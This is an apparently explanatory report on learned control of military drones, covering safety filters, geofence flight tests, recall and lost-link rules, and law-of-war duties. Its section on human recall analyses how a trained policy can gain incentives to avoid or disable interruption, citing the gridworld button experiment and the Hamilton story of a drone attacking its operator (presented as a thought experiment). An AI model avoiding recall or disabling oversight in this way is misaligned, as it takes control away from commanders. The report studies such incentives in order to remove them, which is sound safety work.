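| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The commanded load stayed within the limit, but the measured load overshot by a fraction of a g |
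| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling and descend through the floor | The aircraft stayed between them, with some bobbing near the limits |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it while flying alongside | The aircraft turned and stayed inside |
| Geofence, altitude floor and load together | Tried repeatedly to break them, in one case for ten minutes | The fence and floor held, again with slight overshoots in load |

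Guardrails succeeded at all 14 test points. If these had been random flights, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%. But the pilots were looking for failures, so the tests are more informative than the same number of routine flights.

The load overshoots occurred because the filter capped the commanded load on the assumption that the aircraft would follow it smoothly, but the real control system briefly exceeded the command. The team could leave a wider margin or use a more detailed model. The bobbing occurred because the blending passed control back and forth between the pilot and the backup manoeuvre. A stronger backup command would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests because Guardrails did not control airspeed and had no limit that would have prevented this.

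On these flights, the commands came from a human, not a learned policy. In principle this makes no difference, because the filter works the same way whatever the source of the command. Molnar and colleagues tested a learned controller in simulation, using a detailed model of the X-62A based on flight data. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew the simulated aircraft towards another one, and the filter changed the network's commands enough to avoid a collision.

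That was a fairly easy test, because the network had learned only to hold a steady altitude, heading and speed. A penetration policy with a goal beyond the fence could push against the filter at every step, as the pilots did. Neither study tested a learned policy with that incentive on a real aircraft.

### A filter against constrained training

*Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (Squires, Odom and Kira, 2025) directly compares filters with constrained training. In its first task, a simulated fixed-wing drone follows five waypoints while staying within limits on speed, pitch and minimum altitude. The reward conflicts with these limits by design. The drone can climb or descend only about 17 metres between waypoints without breaking the pitch limit, but some waypoints are up to 25 metres above or below the previous one.

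The experiment compared the filtered policy with five others. One ignored safety, and four used established methods for limiting cost, including a Lagrange multiplier. Each of these five had at least 10,000 training episodes in which it broke a limit at least once. The filtered policy had none. It also earned more reward than any of the four cost-limiting methods, and about as much as the policy that ignored safety. Two of the cost-limiting methods, including one with a multiplier, came close to zero cost late in training but never learned the task.

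The comparison isn't quite even, because Squires and colleagues derived the filter from the aircraft's equations of motion, while the other methods had to learn the effects of their actions by trial and error. The zero confirms that the mathematics works when the model is correct, but it does not test how the filter would perform if the model were wrong.

In their second task, a self-driving car had to obey the speed limit, keep a safe distance and stay on the road. The cost was 1 for each step that broke a limit, and leaving the road ended the episode. A car that stayed on the road but followed too closely for 100 steps would have a cost of 100, while one that drove off the road immediately would have a cost of 1. Squires and colleagues report that the methods trained to reduce cost appeared to learn to crash early. A drone could learn to do the same if the cost counted steps outside the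 boundary and a crash ended the count. The designer could prevent this by giving a crash the same cost as the longest possible violation.

The study also compared a sophisticated filter, which looked for the safe command closest to the policy's own, with a crude one that replaced every unsafe command with the same manoeuvre. In the aeroplane task, the policies trained with the two filters earned nearly the same reward, although the crude filter should have disrupted the aeroplane more. The crude filter also intervened less often, and Squires and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to avoid triggering it. The sophisticated filter did better in the car task, but training with it took three times as long.

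### Whether a policy comes to rely on its filter

Training with a filter can teach a policy something about safety if the policy learns to avoid triggering the filter, but it can also leave the policy dependent on the filter. Suppose the drone is 200 metres from the fence and the filter lets it move at most 20 metres closer. Commands to move 20, 25 or 100 metres closer all produce the same 20-metre move and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't train the policy to prefer the safe command. If someone later switches off the filter, the drone may move 100 metres closer.

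Hamilton and colleagues looked for this kind of dependence by training 880 policies, some with one of four kinds of filter and some with none. They varied whether the policy was penalised for unsafe behaviour and whether the training program was given the corrected command. They then tested the policies with the filter on and off. They concluded that training with a filter "always runs the risk of forming dependence". They also criticised earlier comparisons, some of which gave the filtered policies easier starting positions. When they corrected for such differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

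Yang and colleagues found a way to reduce dependence on the filter. Policies trained with a filter alone did markedly worse without it, but those also rewarded for obeying the barrier rule kept working after it was removed. A humanoid robot trained this way climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without a filter. In the example above, a penalty that grew with the size of each correction would make the 20-metre command the best of the three. This brings back a penalty that other rewards can outweigh, but the filter still enforces the limit as long as it stays on.

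Adding the filter only after training has drawbacks too. In *FAITH* (2026), a policy trained this way earned less reward because it had not adapted to the corrections, and safety also fell slightly. Safety may have fallen because the filter was also learned, and the policy's unsafe commands made a good filter harder to learn. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls for using the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy can learn to complete its task without triggering unnecessary corrections.

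The filter's corrections can also become rarer during training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter for a simulated drifting car changed the policy's commands heavily at first and less often later. When *Learning When to Act* (2026) removed both the filter and its penalty, one measure of how far a simulated quadcopter strayed from its intended state tripled.

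*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained through a filter can reach the same long-run performance as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. Many researchers have assumed that a filter must limit what a policy can eventually achieve, because it blocks some of the exploration. The proof concerns performance with the filter in place, so it doesn't conflict with Hamilton and colleagues' warning about removing the filter.

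If a drone must stay within a boundary, it makes sense to train it with the filter on and keep the filter on in flight. How much the policy depends on the filter still matters, because filters can fail. A reviewer should also test the policy with the filter off and record how many commands the filter changes in normal flight. If it changes one in three, almost any fault in the filter will affect where the drone goes.

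### Errors in the model and the measurements

The filter's guarantee depends on the aircraft moving as the model predicts. Suppose a wind missing from the model pushes the drone 3 metres closer to the fence at every step. At 200 metres from the fence, the filter allows a move of 20 metres, but the drone closes by 23. If the policy keeps flying toward the fence as fast as the filter allows, the drone crosses it on the twentieth step and eventually settles 30 metres outside.

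The 30 metres is the error per step divided by the fraction in the rule (3 ÷ 0.1). Yang and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for the small errors from simulating continuous motion in steps. If the designers know the largest possible error, they can move the filter's fence inwards by that amount. With a fraction of 50%, the drone would end up only 6 metres outside, but the filter would intervene much later.

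Guardrails used a deliberately simple model that treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind. Molnar and colleagues left out limits on how hard the aircraft can manoeuvre, so their proof doesn't cover cases where the only safe command is more than the aircraft can do. They adjusted their filter until its commands looked reasonable in simulation.

A filter also needs an accurate measurement of the quantity it limits. If a false satellite signal shifts the drone's estimated position by 150 metres, the fence the filter enforces shifts by the same distance, and the drone can cross the real boundary without triggering a correction. Other limits depend on things no sensor measures, such as whether an attack's expected harm to civilians is excessive, so a filter can't enforce the legal duty to avoid such attacks in the way it enforces a minimum altitude.

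The table compares the three ways of discouraging or preventing a violation.

| | Penalty | Budget | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer chooses | The size of the penalty | The average amount of violation allowed | The limit and how quickly the aircraft may approach it |
| When it acts | During training | During training | On every command in flight, and in training if wanted |
| Whether reward can outweigh it | Yes | Not on average, if training succeeds, but it can on a single flight | No |
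| Violations during training | Expected | Expected | None, if the filter is on and its model is correct |
| What it needs | A simulator that detects violations | The same, plus enough flights to estimate the average | A model of the aircraft and a measurement on board |
| How it can fail | The policy pays the penalty, or refuses to fly | A few flights use up the whole allowance | The model or measurement is wrong, or no command meets every limit |

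Designers can use penalties, budgets and filters on the same drone. A penalty suits a preference that can be traded off, such as arriving early. A budget suits total exposure across many flights, if the commander accepts that some flights will have more than others. A geofence or a minimum altitude needs a filter, because a single violation can endanger people below even when the average across flights is acceptable.

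### When two limits conflict

Suppose the drone is again 200 metres from the fence, and the filter lets it move at most 20 metres closer. Another aircraft is approaching from behind, and the drone has to move at least 30 metres towards the fence to keep the required separation. The drone can satisfy either limit alone, but not both.

Squires and colleagues prove that a filter can combine two limits if at least one command satisfies both in every situation the filter has to handle. Molnar and colleagues describe the general conditions for combining limits as an open problem. Guardrails largely avoided conflicts because one manoeuvre satisfied several limits. For example, a level turn away from the fence also keeps the aircraft above the floor and below the ceiling.

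Limits can depend on each other. In Squires and colleagues' aircraft model, a minimum speed is not always enforceable by itself, because an aeroplane climbing too steeply may slow down even at full thrust. A limit on pitch prevents climbs that steep.

The hardest conflict on a penetration mission arises when an opponent is closing in and the drone can survive only by crossing the boundary. The filter can't calculate which limit should give way, so the designers have to decide beforehand. One option is to enforce the boundary and leave survival to the reward, so that the drone stays inside even if it is destroyed. A technical reason for this choice is that the filter can't guarantee survival, which would require a reliable model of the opponent's movements and weapons, whereas the geofence is fixed. The drone also has nobody on board, while the boundary may protect airliners or a neutral country.

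The other option is to allow a crossing when the drone would otherwise be lost, but this makes the boundary depend on the policy's behaviour again. If a shortcut to the goal lies outside the permitted area, a policy trained with this exception could earn more reward by flying close to an opponent near the fence, because the resulting emergency would allow it to cross.

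## Human authorisation, recall and loss of the radio link

A safety filter enforces limits that the designers set before take-off. During the flight, a commander may also want to approve an attack, change the destination or recall the aircraft. The table shows four places where such a command can enter the system.

| Where the command enters | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the policy | A "return" signal joins the sensor readings | The policy has learned to respond to the signal |
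| Choice of behaviour | A pilot selects "patrol" or "intercept", and a learned policy flies it | The old behaviour stops as soon as the pilot selects a new one |
| Override | A separate autopilot takes over and flies home | The order arrives, and the policy can't affect the switch |
| Lock on the weapon | The weapon can't fire until a person approves the attack | The person has good information, and the policy can't affect the lock |

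Giving the policy the recall order as an input is the most flexible option, because the policy can then look for a safe way home. But the policy has to learn to obey the order, and whether it does depends on the reward function. An override that hands control to a simple autopilot works regardless of the reward function, though the autopilot may choose a worse route back.

### What a recall costs the policy

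Suppose a drone receives a reward of 100 for reaching its goal and 0 for a recalled flight, and has a 90% chance of reaching the goal when the recall order arrives. If we ignore discounting and any penalty for losing the aircraft, the expected reward is 90 for continuing and 0 for turning back. If the order is only an input to the policy, training will teach the policy to ignore it.

A penalty above 90 for ignoring orders makes obeying the better choice once an order has arrived. But the policy still loses 90 points with each order, so it scores higher when fewer orders arrive. If recalls come on 20% of flights, the average return is 0.8 × 90, or 72. A behaviour that halved the rate of recalls would raise the average to 81, and training would favour it if it lost fewer than 9 points per flight in other ways. This can happen even if the policy has no concept of a commander, because training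 strengthens whatever behaviour led to higher scores.

Simply arriving sooner can be such a behaviour. In the earlier three-choice example, a loss penalty of 200 made the drone take the 30-step detour instead of the riskier 10-step direct route. Now suppose each step is followed by a 1% chance of a recall, which ends the flight with no further reward.

| | Direct route | Detour | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
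| No recalls | 63.0 | 69.7 | Detour |
| 1% chance of recall after each step | 56.7 | 51.7 | Direct |

A constant chance of recall reduces the expected value of later rewards in the same way as a discount factor. If the chance is 1% per step, a discount factor of 0.99 effectively becomes 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. The drone then switches to the more dangerous route because that route leaves the commander less time to recall it. Designers who add random recalls to training to teach obedience may therefore also teach the drone to take more risk to finish sooner.

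Leike and colleagues tested a more direct version of the problem in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Their agent had to cross a small grid where a supervisor might stop it, but it could press a button to turn the interruptions off. An agent trained with a standard learning method took a detour to press the button, because finishing more often was worth the extra steps. This result required a button within the agent's reach. If the policy cannot change the number of orders or their effect, training cannot reinforce this kind of behaviour.

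### Colonel Hamilton's drone

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's published summary, he described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missile sites, while a human operator had the final say on each attack. The drone lost points when the operator refused an attack, so it killed the operator. After its trainers penalised killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

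News outlets around the world reported the story as an actual simulation. An Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run one. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that nobody would need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

The story is therefore not evidence that any drone, real or simulated, has behaved this way. It does illustrate the arithmetic above, in which a refusal lowers the score, and the familiar problem that penalising one exploit can leave another open.

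For a real training run to end like this, the simulator would also have to include the operator and the tower as objects the drone can attack. The policy would then have to try those attacks during training, because it has no other way to learn that they raise its score.

Most importantly, Hamilton's drone gains from the operator's death only if it is free to attack when no order arrives. Suppose the operator allows 80% of attacks. Losing the operator raises the share of permitted attacks to 100% if the drone may attack unless someone forbids it, but lowers the share to zero if the drone needs approval for each attack.

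Requiring approval removes this incentive for attacks, but recall is harder. An aircraft already on its way normally continues until someone tells it to stop, so silence counts as permission unless the designers set its permission to expire.

### Removing the incentive

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that receives more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, a person switches it off and carries it in. These interruptions reduce the robot's outdoor reward, so it may learn to stay inside even in dry weather. Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. An agent is safely interruptible, in their sense, if it still learns what would be best without interruptions.

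They prove that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions. Sarsa, the related method described earlier, doesn't, although a modified version does. Suppose going on from a certain point is worth 90, turning back is worth 0, and an override turns the drone back on half its flights. Q-learning still values that point at 90, because it assumes the drone will take the best next action. Sarsa includes the forced turns, so its estimate falls towards 45, and the drone learns to avoid places where recalls are common.

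This works only if the training program records the recall as an action, such as turning for home. If the simulator instead ends the flight with a reward of 0 when the order arrives, Q-learning includes those zeros in its estimates and the incentive returns.

The guarantee also holds only in the long run, and only if the agent keeps exploring despite the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without estimating values first, can easily have the same property. A policy optimised as if the drone will never be recalled also has no incentive to save fuel for an early return.

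Another approach is to compensate the policy for the recall. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analyse a version that Armstrong had proposed earlier. When the order arrives, the drone receives the return it could have expected from continuing, which is 90 in the example. If V is that expected return and p is the chance of a recall, then continuing is worth

(1 − p)V + pV = V

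The chance of a recall no longer affects the policy's expected reward, so the policy gains nothing by avoiding orders or hurrying to arrive before one. But the compensating reward has to be accurate. At 80 points, the policy would still score higher without a recall, and at 100 it would score higher by provoking one. A neural network estimates V, and such estimates tend to be least reliable in rare situations, where a commander may be most likely to intervene. A drone's shutdown mechanism also includes its radio link, and Soares and colleagues point out that an indifferent agent has no reason to keep such a mechanism working.

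Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) look for a positive reason for a robot to accept human control. In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to allow or stop the action. The robot doesn't know how much the person values the action. Suppose a drone's mission has a 70% chance of being worth 100 to its commander and a 30% chance of doing harm, worth −150.

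| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Go ahead without asking | 70 − 45 = 25 |
| Go home | 0 |
| Ask a commander who is always right | 70 |
| Ask a commander who is wrong one time in five | 0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 45 = 47 |

Asking the commander is the best choice here because the commander knows something the drone doesn't. The advantage disappears if the commander is wrong more than about 39% of the time, or if the drone is nearly certain. If the drone is 99% confident that the mission is worth 100, going ahead has an expected value of 97.5, compared with 78.9 for asking a commander who is wrong one time in five.

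An ordinary learned policy is like the nearly certain drone because its reward function sets the goal's value at 100 and has no term for the possibility that the commander now wants something else. To use the result, designers would need a policy that treats the reward as uncertain evidence of what people want. Carey (2018) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that even this can fail if the robot starts from wrong assumptions about what the person might value.

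The most practical remedy is to prevent the policy from affecting the command channel. The radio receiver, the override and the weapon lock can run on separate hardware whose settings the policy cannot change. An override then replaces the policy's commands, as a safety filter does, and obeying a recall no longer depends on the reward. The simulator can also issue recalls at random, regardless of what the drone does, and leave their effect out of the score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops a general version of this idea, in which an agent is trained without credit for effects that pass through parts of the world it shouldn't use as a means to its goal.

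On an aircraft, the separation is incomplete because the policy chooses the route, and the route affects the radio link. The designers therefore need a separate limit on how long the aircraft may be out of contact and a rule for what it does when it loses contact.

### When the radio link fails

An override is useless if the order never reaches the aircraft. Hills, distance, faults and jamming can all break the link, and the aircraft may be unable to tell which is the cause. Designers have four basic options, each with a different risk.

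| Response | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The mission doesn't go on without human control | An opponent can stop missions just by jamming, and the way home may cross defended airspace |
| Hold | The link has time to recover | The aircraft uses fuel and stays where an opponent may find it |
| Continue | The mission can succeed despite jamming | Nobody can cancel it if the situation changes |
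| Self-deactivate | An armed aircraft doesn't fly on without control | Wreckage can hit people below, and an opponent may recover the parts |

Responses to a lost radio link can be combined. An aircraft could hold for a few minutes and then return, or lock its weapons at once and keep flying. The right combination depends on the mission and the location, since holding near an airport carries very different risks from holding over empty sea.

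The choice also affects the recall incentive. In the earlier example, the drone's flights are worth 90 without recalls and 72 when 20% of them are recalled.

| Rule when the link fails | Expected return with the link | Expected return if the link fails at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 72 | 90 |
| Return | 72 | 0 |

Returning when the link fails is the safer rule in this respect. It lowers the policy's score, so training favours staying in contact without an extra reward. If the drone instead continues without a link, its policy scores higher when the link fails.

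If drones always return when they lose the radio link, an opponent who can jam 60% of flights can stop 60% of missions without firing a shot. The force can use links that are harder to jam. In Ukraine, both sides have flown small drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, though the cable limits their range. Otherwise, the drone has to do more without its operator. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%, which gives an army at war a strong reason to adopt it.

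A drone that continues without a link might just navigate, attack a target that a person chose before the link failed, or choose a new target. Only a drone that chooses its own target is clearly an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. Jamming is a strong argument for autonomous navigation, which leaves the decision to attack with a person, but a much weaker one for letting software choose targets.

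If the radio link fails after a person has approved a target, the approval can become out of date while nobody can withdraw it. Suppose that in each minute there is a 1% chance of a change that would make the commander cancel, such as a civilian vehicle arriving. After 20 minutes, the chance that the approval is out of date is 18%. If the approval expires after five minutes without contact, the chance stays below 5%, but the drone has to abandon any attack that takes longer.

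### Who decided what in the 2026 tests

The US Air Force calls its drone wingmen Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCAs. Two models, Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance, are entering production. The Air Force wants more than 150 of them by the end of the decade, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

In July 2026, a Fury fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert at a target that existed only as data. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the same announcement, General Dale White says such tests show the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously within limits the pilot sets. The two statements are compatible if a person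 decides to attack and the aircraft then carries out the steps.

An Anduril executive describes that order of events in Trevithick (2026), *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. The company's Lattice software took in data on the target's position and movement, an operator then authorised this particular attack by ordering the aircraft to engage, and it fired. Neither account says how long the operator had to decide, whether the operator could still cancel after giving the order, or whether any of the software was trained with reinforcement learning. Because the target was digital, the test couldn't show whether the operator would have noticed if a real target had been an airliner.

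In November, a Vengeance fired the same type of missile, also at a digital target. DefenseScoop doesn't report who authorised that shot, what software the aircraft used or how the software was trained. The Air Force's July statement covers the whole programme and would have required a person to authorise the shot. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* lists RTX Collins as the supplier of mission software for the Vengeance and Shield AI for the Fury, but that doesn't establish which software ran on a particular flight.

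In the October test, an F-22 fighter pilot directed a single Fury drone using what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives" (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The pilot chose the behaviour, in the terms of the first table, and the drone's autonomy software turned it into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. That description does not identify the software product or how its developers trained it. A year earlier, an F-22 pilot had used a tablet to control a different drone, the MQ-20 (Defense One, 2025, *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight*).

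The formation flight reported in November took place on 26 October (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). Two Furies flew coordinated combat manoeuvres over a Nevada test range, according to the Greek report *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026). They were practising the longer-range tactics mentioned earlier, and Stassis identifies the software in control as Shield AI's Hivemind. The flight tested coordination between aircraft, and the programme's two reported missile firings took place on other occasions.

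Knowing the model of an aircraft isn't enough to tell which software is controlling it. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026) describes a Fury that used both programs during one flight. Shield AI said Hivemind had handled mid-mission updates, which is the ability a commander needs to redirect a drone. In The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026), the company also says Hivemind can reroute the aircraft around no-fly zones. Neither ability requires reinforcement learning, since hand-written rules or a graph planner could do the same.

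In 2021 Shield AI bought Heron Systems, whose learned agent had won the simulated dogfights against a human pilot described earlier. That makes a learned component in Hivemind plausible, but these accounts of the CCA flights don't establish that there was one. Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* describes intercepts in other Air Force tests, with agents ranging from scripted rules to deep reinforcement learning.

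The same article describes a test in which an F-15E and an F-16 worked with two XQ-58 drones. It was mainly meant to measure the workload and awareness of a pilot managing several drones while flying a fighter. The team recommended better ways to show in the cockpit what the drones are about to do. Workload limits how carefully a pilot can consider each attack. If four drones each need one decision a minute, the pilot has less than 15 seconds for each decision, because they must also fly the fighter.

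## Which duties under the law of war can be written into the system

A pilot who approves a drone's attack must judge whether the attack is lawful. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and the central ones also bind states outside the treaty as customary law. They impose duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. Engineers can build parts of each duty into a drone, mostly those that concern its position, flight time and the number of times it fires. Whether an attack is lawful also depends on who is near the target and what destroying it would achieve.

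### The three duties

Distinction means telling civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, quoted in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), requires each side to "direct their operations only against military objectives". Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and Article 41 forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or whose wounds have left them defenceless. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A hotel can therefore become a lawful target when troops move in and stop being one when they leave. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the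 attacker to presume that they are.

Proportionality limits the harm that an attack on a lawful target may cause to civilians and civilian objects. Article 51(5)(b) forbids the attack if the expected harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on the outcome. The ICRC reads expected harm to include foreseeable indirect harm, such as the deaths of patients after a strike cuts off a hospital's power.

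Article 57 sets out the precautions that people who plan or decide on an attack must take. They must do everything feasible to check the target, and must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. When two targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians less.

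Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, report that after ten years of talks it is well established that the law of war binds humans, not machines. A software limit can help a commander meet a duty, but the commander is still responsible if the limit fails.

### Whether a route policy falls under them

Article 49 defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary. Fu and Yang's reconnaissance drone carries out no such act, so the rules on attacks don't govern its flight. The ICRC's analysis of autonomous weapons also excludes systems that are autonomous only in navigation.

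Article 57(1) may still apply. It requires constant care to spare civilians in "military operations", a wider term than attacks. Some lawyers read it only as an introduction to the rules on attacks that follow. The ICRC's *Machine autonomy constant care obligation* (2018) rejects that reading and cites a treaty commentary in which operations include "any movements, manoeuvres and other activities". On this view, anyone who sends even an unarmed drone over a town must consider who could be hurt if it crashes.

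The connection is closer when the drone is armed, even if a person chooses the target. Suppose the drone in the earlier three-choice example strikes on arrival, so that the goal bonus rewards the attack. The best policy flies direct and arrives at step 10 if the loss penalty is 100, but takes the detour and arrives at step 30 if the penalty is 130. If 40 people work beside the target until step 20, the value the designer placed on the aircraft determines whether they are there when the weapon explodes. The reward has no term for them, so training does not teach the policy to wait until they leave.

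A commander must therefore approve the time of the strike as well as the target. In this example, the designers could keep the weapon locked until after step 20.

The exposure penalty can also work against the duty to check the target. Suppose each step near the target adds a penalty of 5, and a second look would halve the chance of mistaking a civilian object for the target, from 10% to 5%. If the reward doesn't penalize that mistake, the second look only loses points. Even with a penalty of 80 for a mistake, the second look avoids 4 points of penalty on average but adds 5, so the best policy skips it. A lock that stays closed until a person has seen the images from both looks would enforce the second look whatever the penalties were.

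The ICRC holds that if software also chooses the target, the attack begins when a person activates the system, though it acknowledges that views differ. Because nobody makes a further decision after that, the person has to judge in advance every strike the system might carry out, anywhere it might go and for as long as it stays active. A learned route makes this harder because the person may not know which way the drone will fly. A geofence and a time limit reduce the number of possible strikes the person has to judge.

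### The Red Cross's proposed limits

The ICRC's position paper, first published in October 2025, builds on this reasoning to propose rules that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

The first ban covers unpredictable weapons, whose workings and effects a user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC compares using one to firing blind. It lists weapons that incorporate machine learning and some swarms as likely examples. It is especially concerned about weapons whose behaviour can change after activation.

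A penetration policy that stops learning before take-off avoids that last problem. But nobody can tell how it will behave by reading its neural network, so the evidence that it is predictable has to come from tests. The ban wouldn't apply to a policy merely because it steers, but a policy that steers an autonomous weapon affects where strikes can happen, and the user has to be able to predict that.

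Article 36 requires states party to the treaty to review whether a new weapon is lawful, and the ICRC holds that they must repeat the review after a change to how the weapon functions or what effects it has. If a team retrained a weapon's policy every night, as engineers did with the agents on the X-62A, someone would have to check each new version for such changes.

The second ban covers weapons that target people directly. A lawful target can become a protected person within seconds, and the law recognises no single gesture of surrender. Some states treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while others treat it only as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands may look much like one about to raise a rifle and fire.

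All other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and not a truck or building that is military only because of its current use. The rules would also limit how long a weapon operates, over what area and how many times it strikes, and would allow its use only where no civilians are present. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. If that isn't feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. The ICRC notes that armed forces already use most autonomous weapons against typical military objects, with civilians kept away and an operator watching.

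The limits on area and duration reinforce each other. Suppose a civilian vehicle that matches the target profile appears, on average, once an hour in every 50 square kilometres. A weapon active over 10 square kilometres for half an hour would encounter 0.1 such vehicles on average, while one active over 100 square kilometres for five hours would encounter ten.

### What a geofence or timer can enforce

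The table sorts the three duties and the ICRC's proposed rules by what each would take to carry out.

| Duty or proposed rule | What a geofence, timer or other fixed lock can enforce | What needs reliable perception | What remains a human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | No firing outside an area that a person has checked | Telling a tank from a civilian truck | Whether an object is a military objective now |
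| Proportionality | No attacks close to a known hospital | Detecting people near the target | Whether the expected harm is excessive |
| Precautions | Approval that expires | Noticing that civilians have arrived | Which precautions are feasible, and when to cancel |
| No unpredictable weapons | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | Whether the tests justify relying on the weapon |
| No weapons aimed at people | A target list without people | Not mistaking a person for a listed object | Whether to build or use such a weapon |
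| Only targets military by nature | A fixed list of target types | Matching an object to the list | Which types belong on the list |
| Limited duration | A timer that disarms the weapon | Nothing further | How long the assessment will stay valid |
| Limited area | A geofence | The aircraft's own position | Which area is suitable |
| Limited scale | A counter that stops further strikes | Nothing further | How many strikes to allow |
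| No civilians present | A geofence around an area believed empty | Detecting anyone who enters | Whether the area is really empty |
| Supervision and deactivation | Disarming when the radio link fails | A clear enough picture for the supervisor | When to intervene |

Limits on duration, area and scale are the easiest to enforce because they depend on the drone's own clock, position and strike count. They are also the least affected by how the policy was trained, as long as they are enforced outside the policy.

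Perception is harder, and accuracy in a test can be misleading. Suppose software recognises 95% of military trucks and mistakes 5% of civilian trucks for military ones. If 10 of the 100 trucks on a road are military, the software flags about 9.5 military trucks and 4.5 civilian ones, so almost a third of the flagged trucks are civilian. If only one truck in 100 is military, about 84% of the trucks flagged by the same software are civilian. This supports the ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to places where there are no civilians.

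The ICRC also says technical features don't by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions. A commander can't excuse the lack of a last check by saying the weapon acts too fast for one. If the commander could feasibly use another weapon that would allow a person to step in and reduce civilian harm, the law may require the commander to choose it.

### From an ethical governor to separate legal tests

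Researchers have also tried to encode the legal judgements themselves. In 2009 the roboticist Arkin and colleagues demonstrated a prototype "ethical governor", a program that could block a robot from using lethal force in ways that broke written rules. The rules came from the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on when to fire.

The governor works much like the safety filters described earlier, but a geofence filter needs only a position and a boundary. To apply a legal rule about civilians correctly, the governor needs accurate information about whether the people at a site are civilians.

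A later design separates establishing the facts from applying the law. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022) presented the first version, and *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) developed it further. The design is based on the steps NATO commanders follow in choosing targets, and it gives each legal test its own module.

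The first group of modules lists the possible attacks, removes those aimed at unlawful targets and predicts the results of the rest. It then scores each result for military advantage and civilian harm. Since the results are uncertain, the program multiplies each score by the probability of that result and adds up the products. The second group applies the legal tests. The first group can use machine learning, but Zurek and colleagues want the legal tests written as explicit rules that a person can inspect.

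In the 2022 version, an attack passes the proportionality test if

expected civilian harm ÷ expected military advantage ≤ p

where p is the highest ratio that doesn't count as excessive. A second test keeps the attack with the lowest ratio, to minimise harm. With invented scores and p = 0.5, three options might look like this:

| Option | Advantage | Harm | Harm ÷ advantage | Proportionality test | Harm-minimising test |
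|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | Pass | Fail |
| B | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | Pass | Pass |
| C | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | Fail | Fail |

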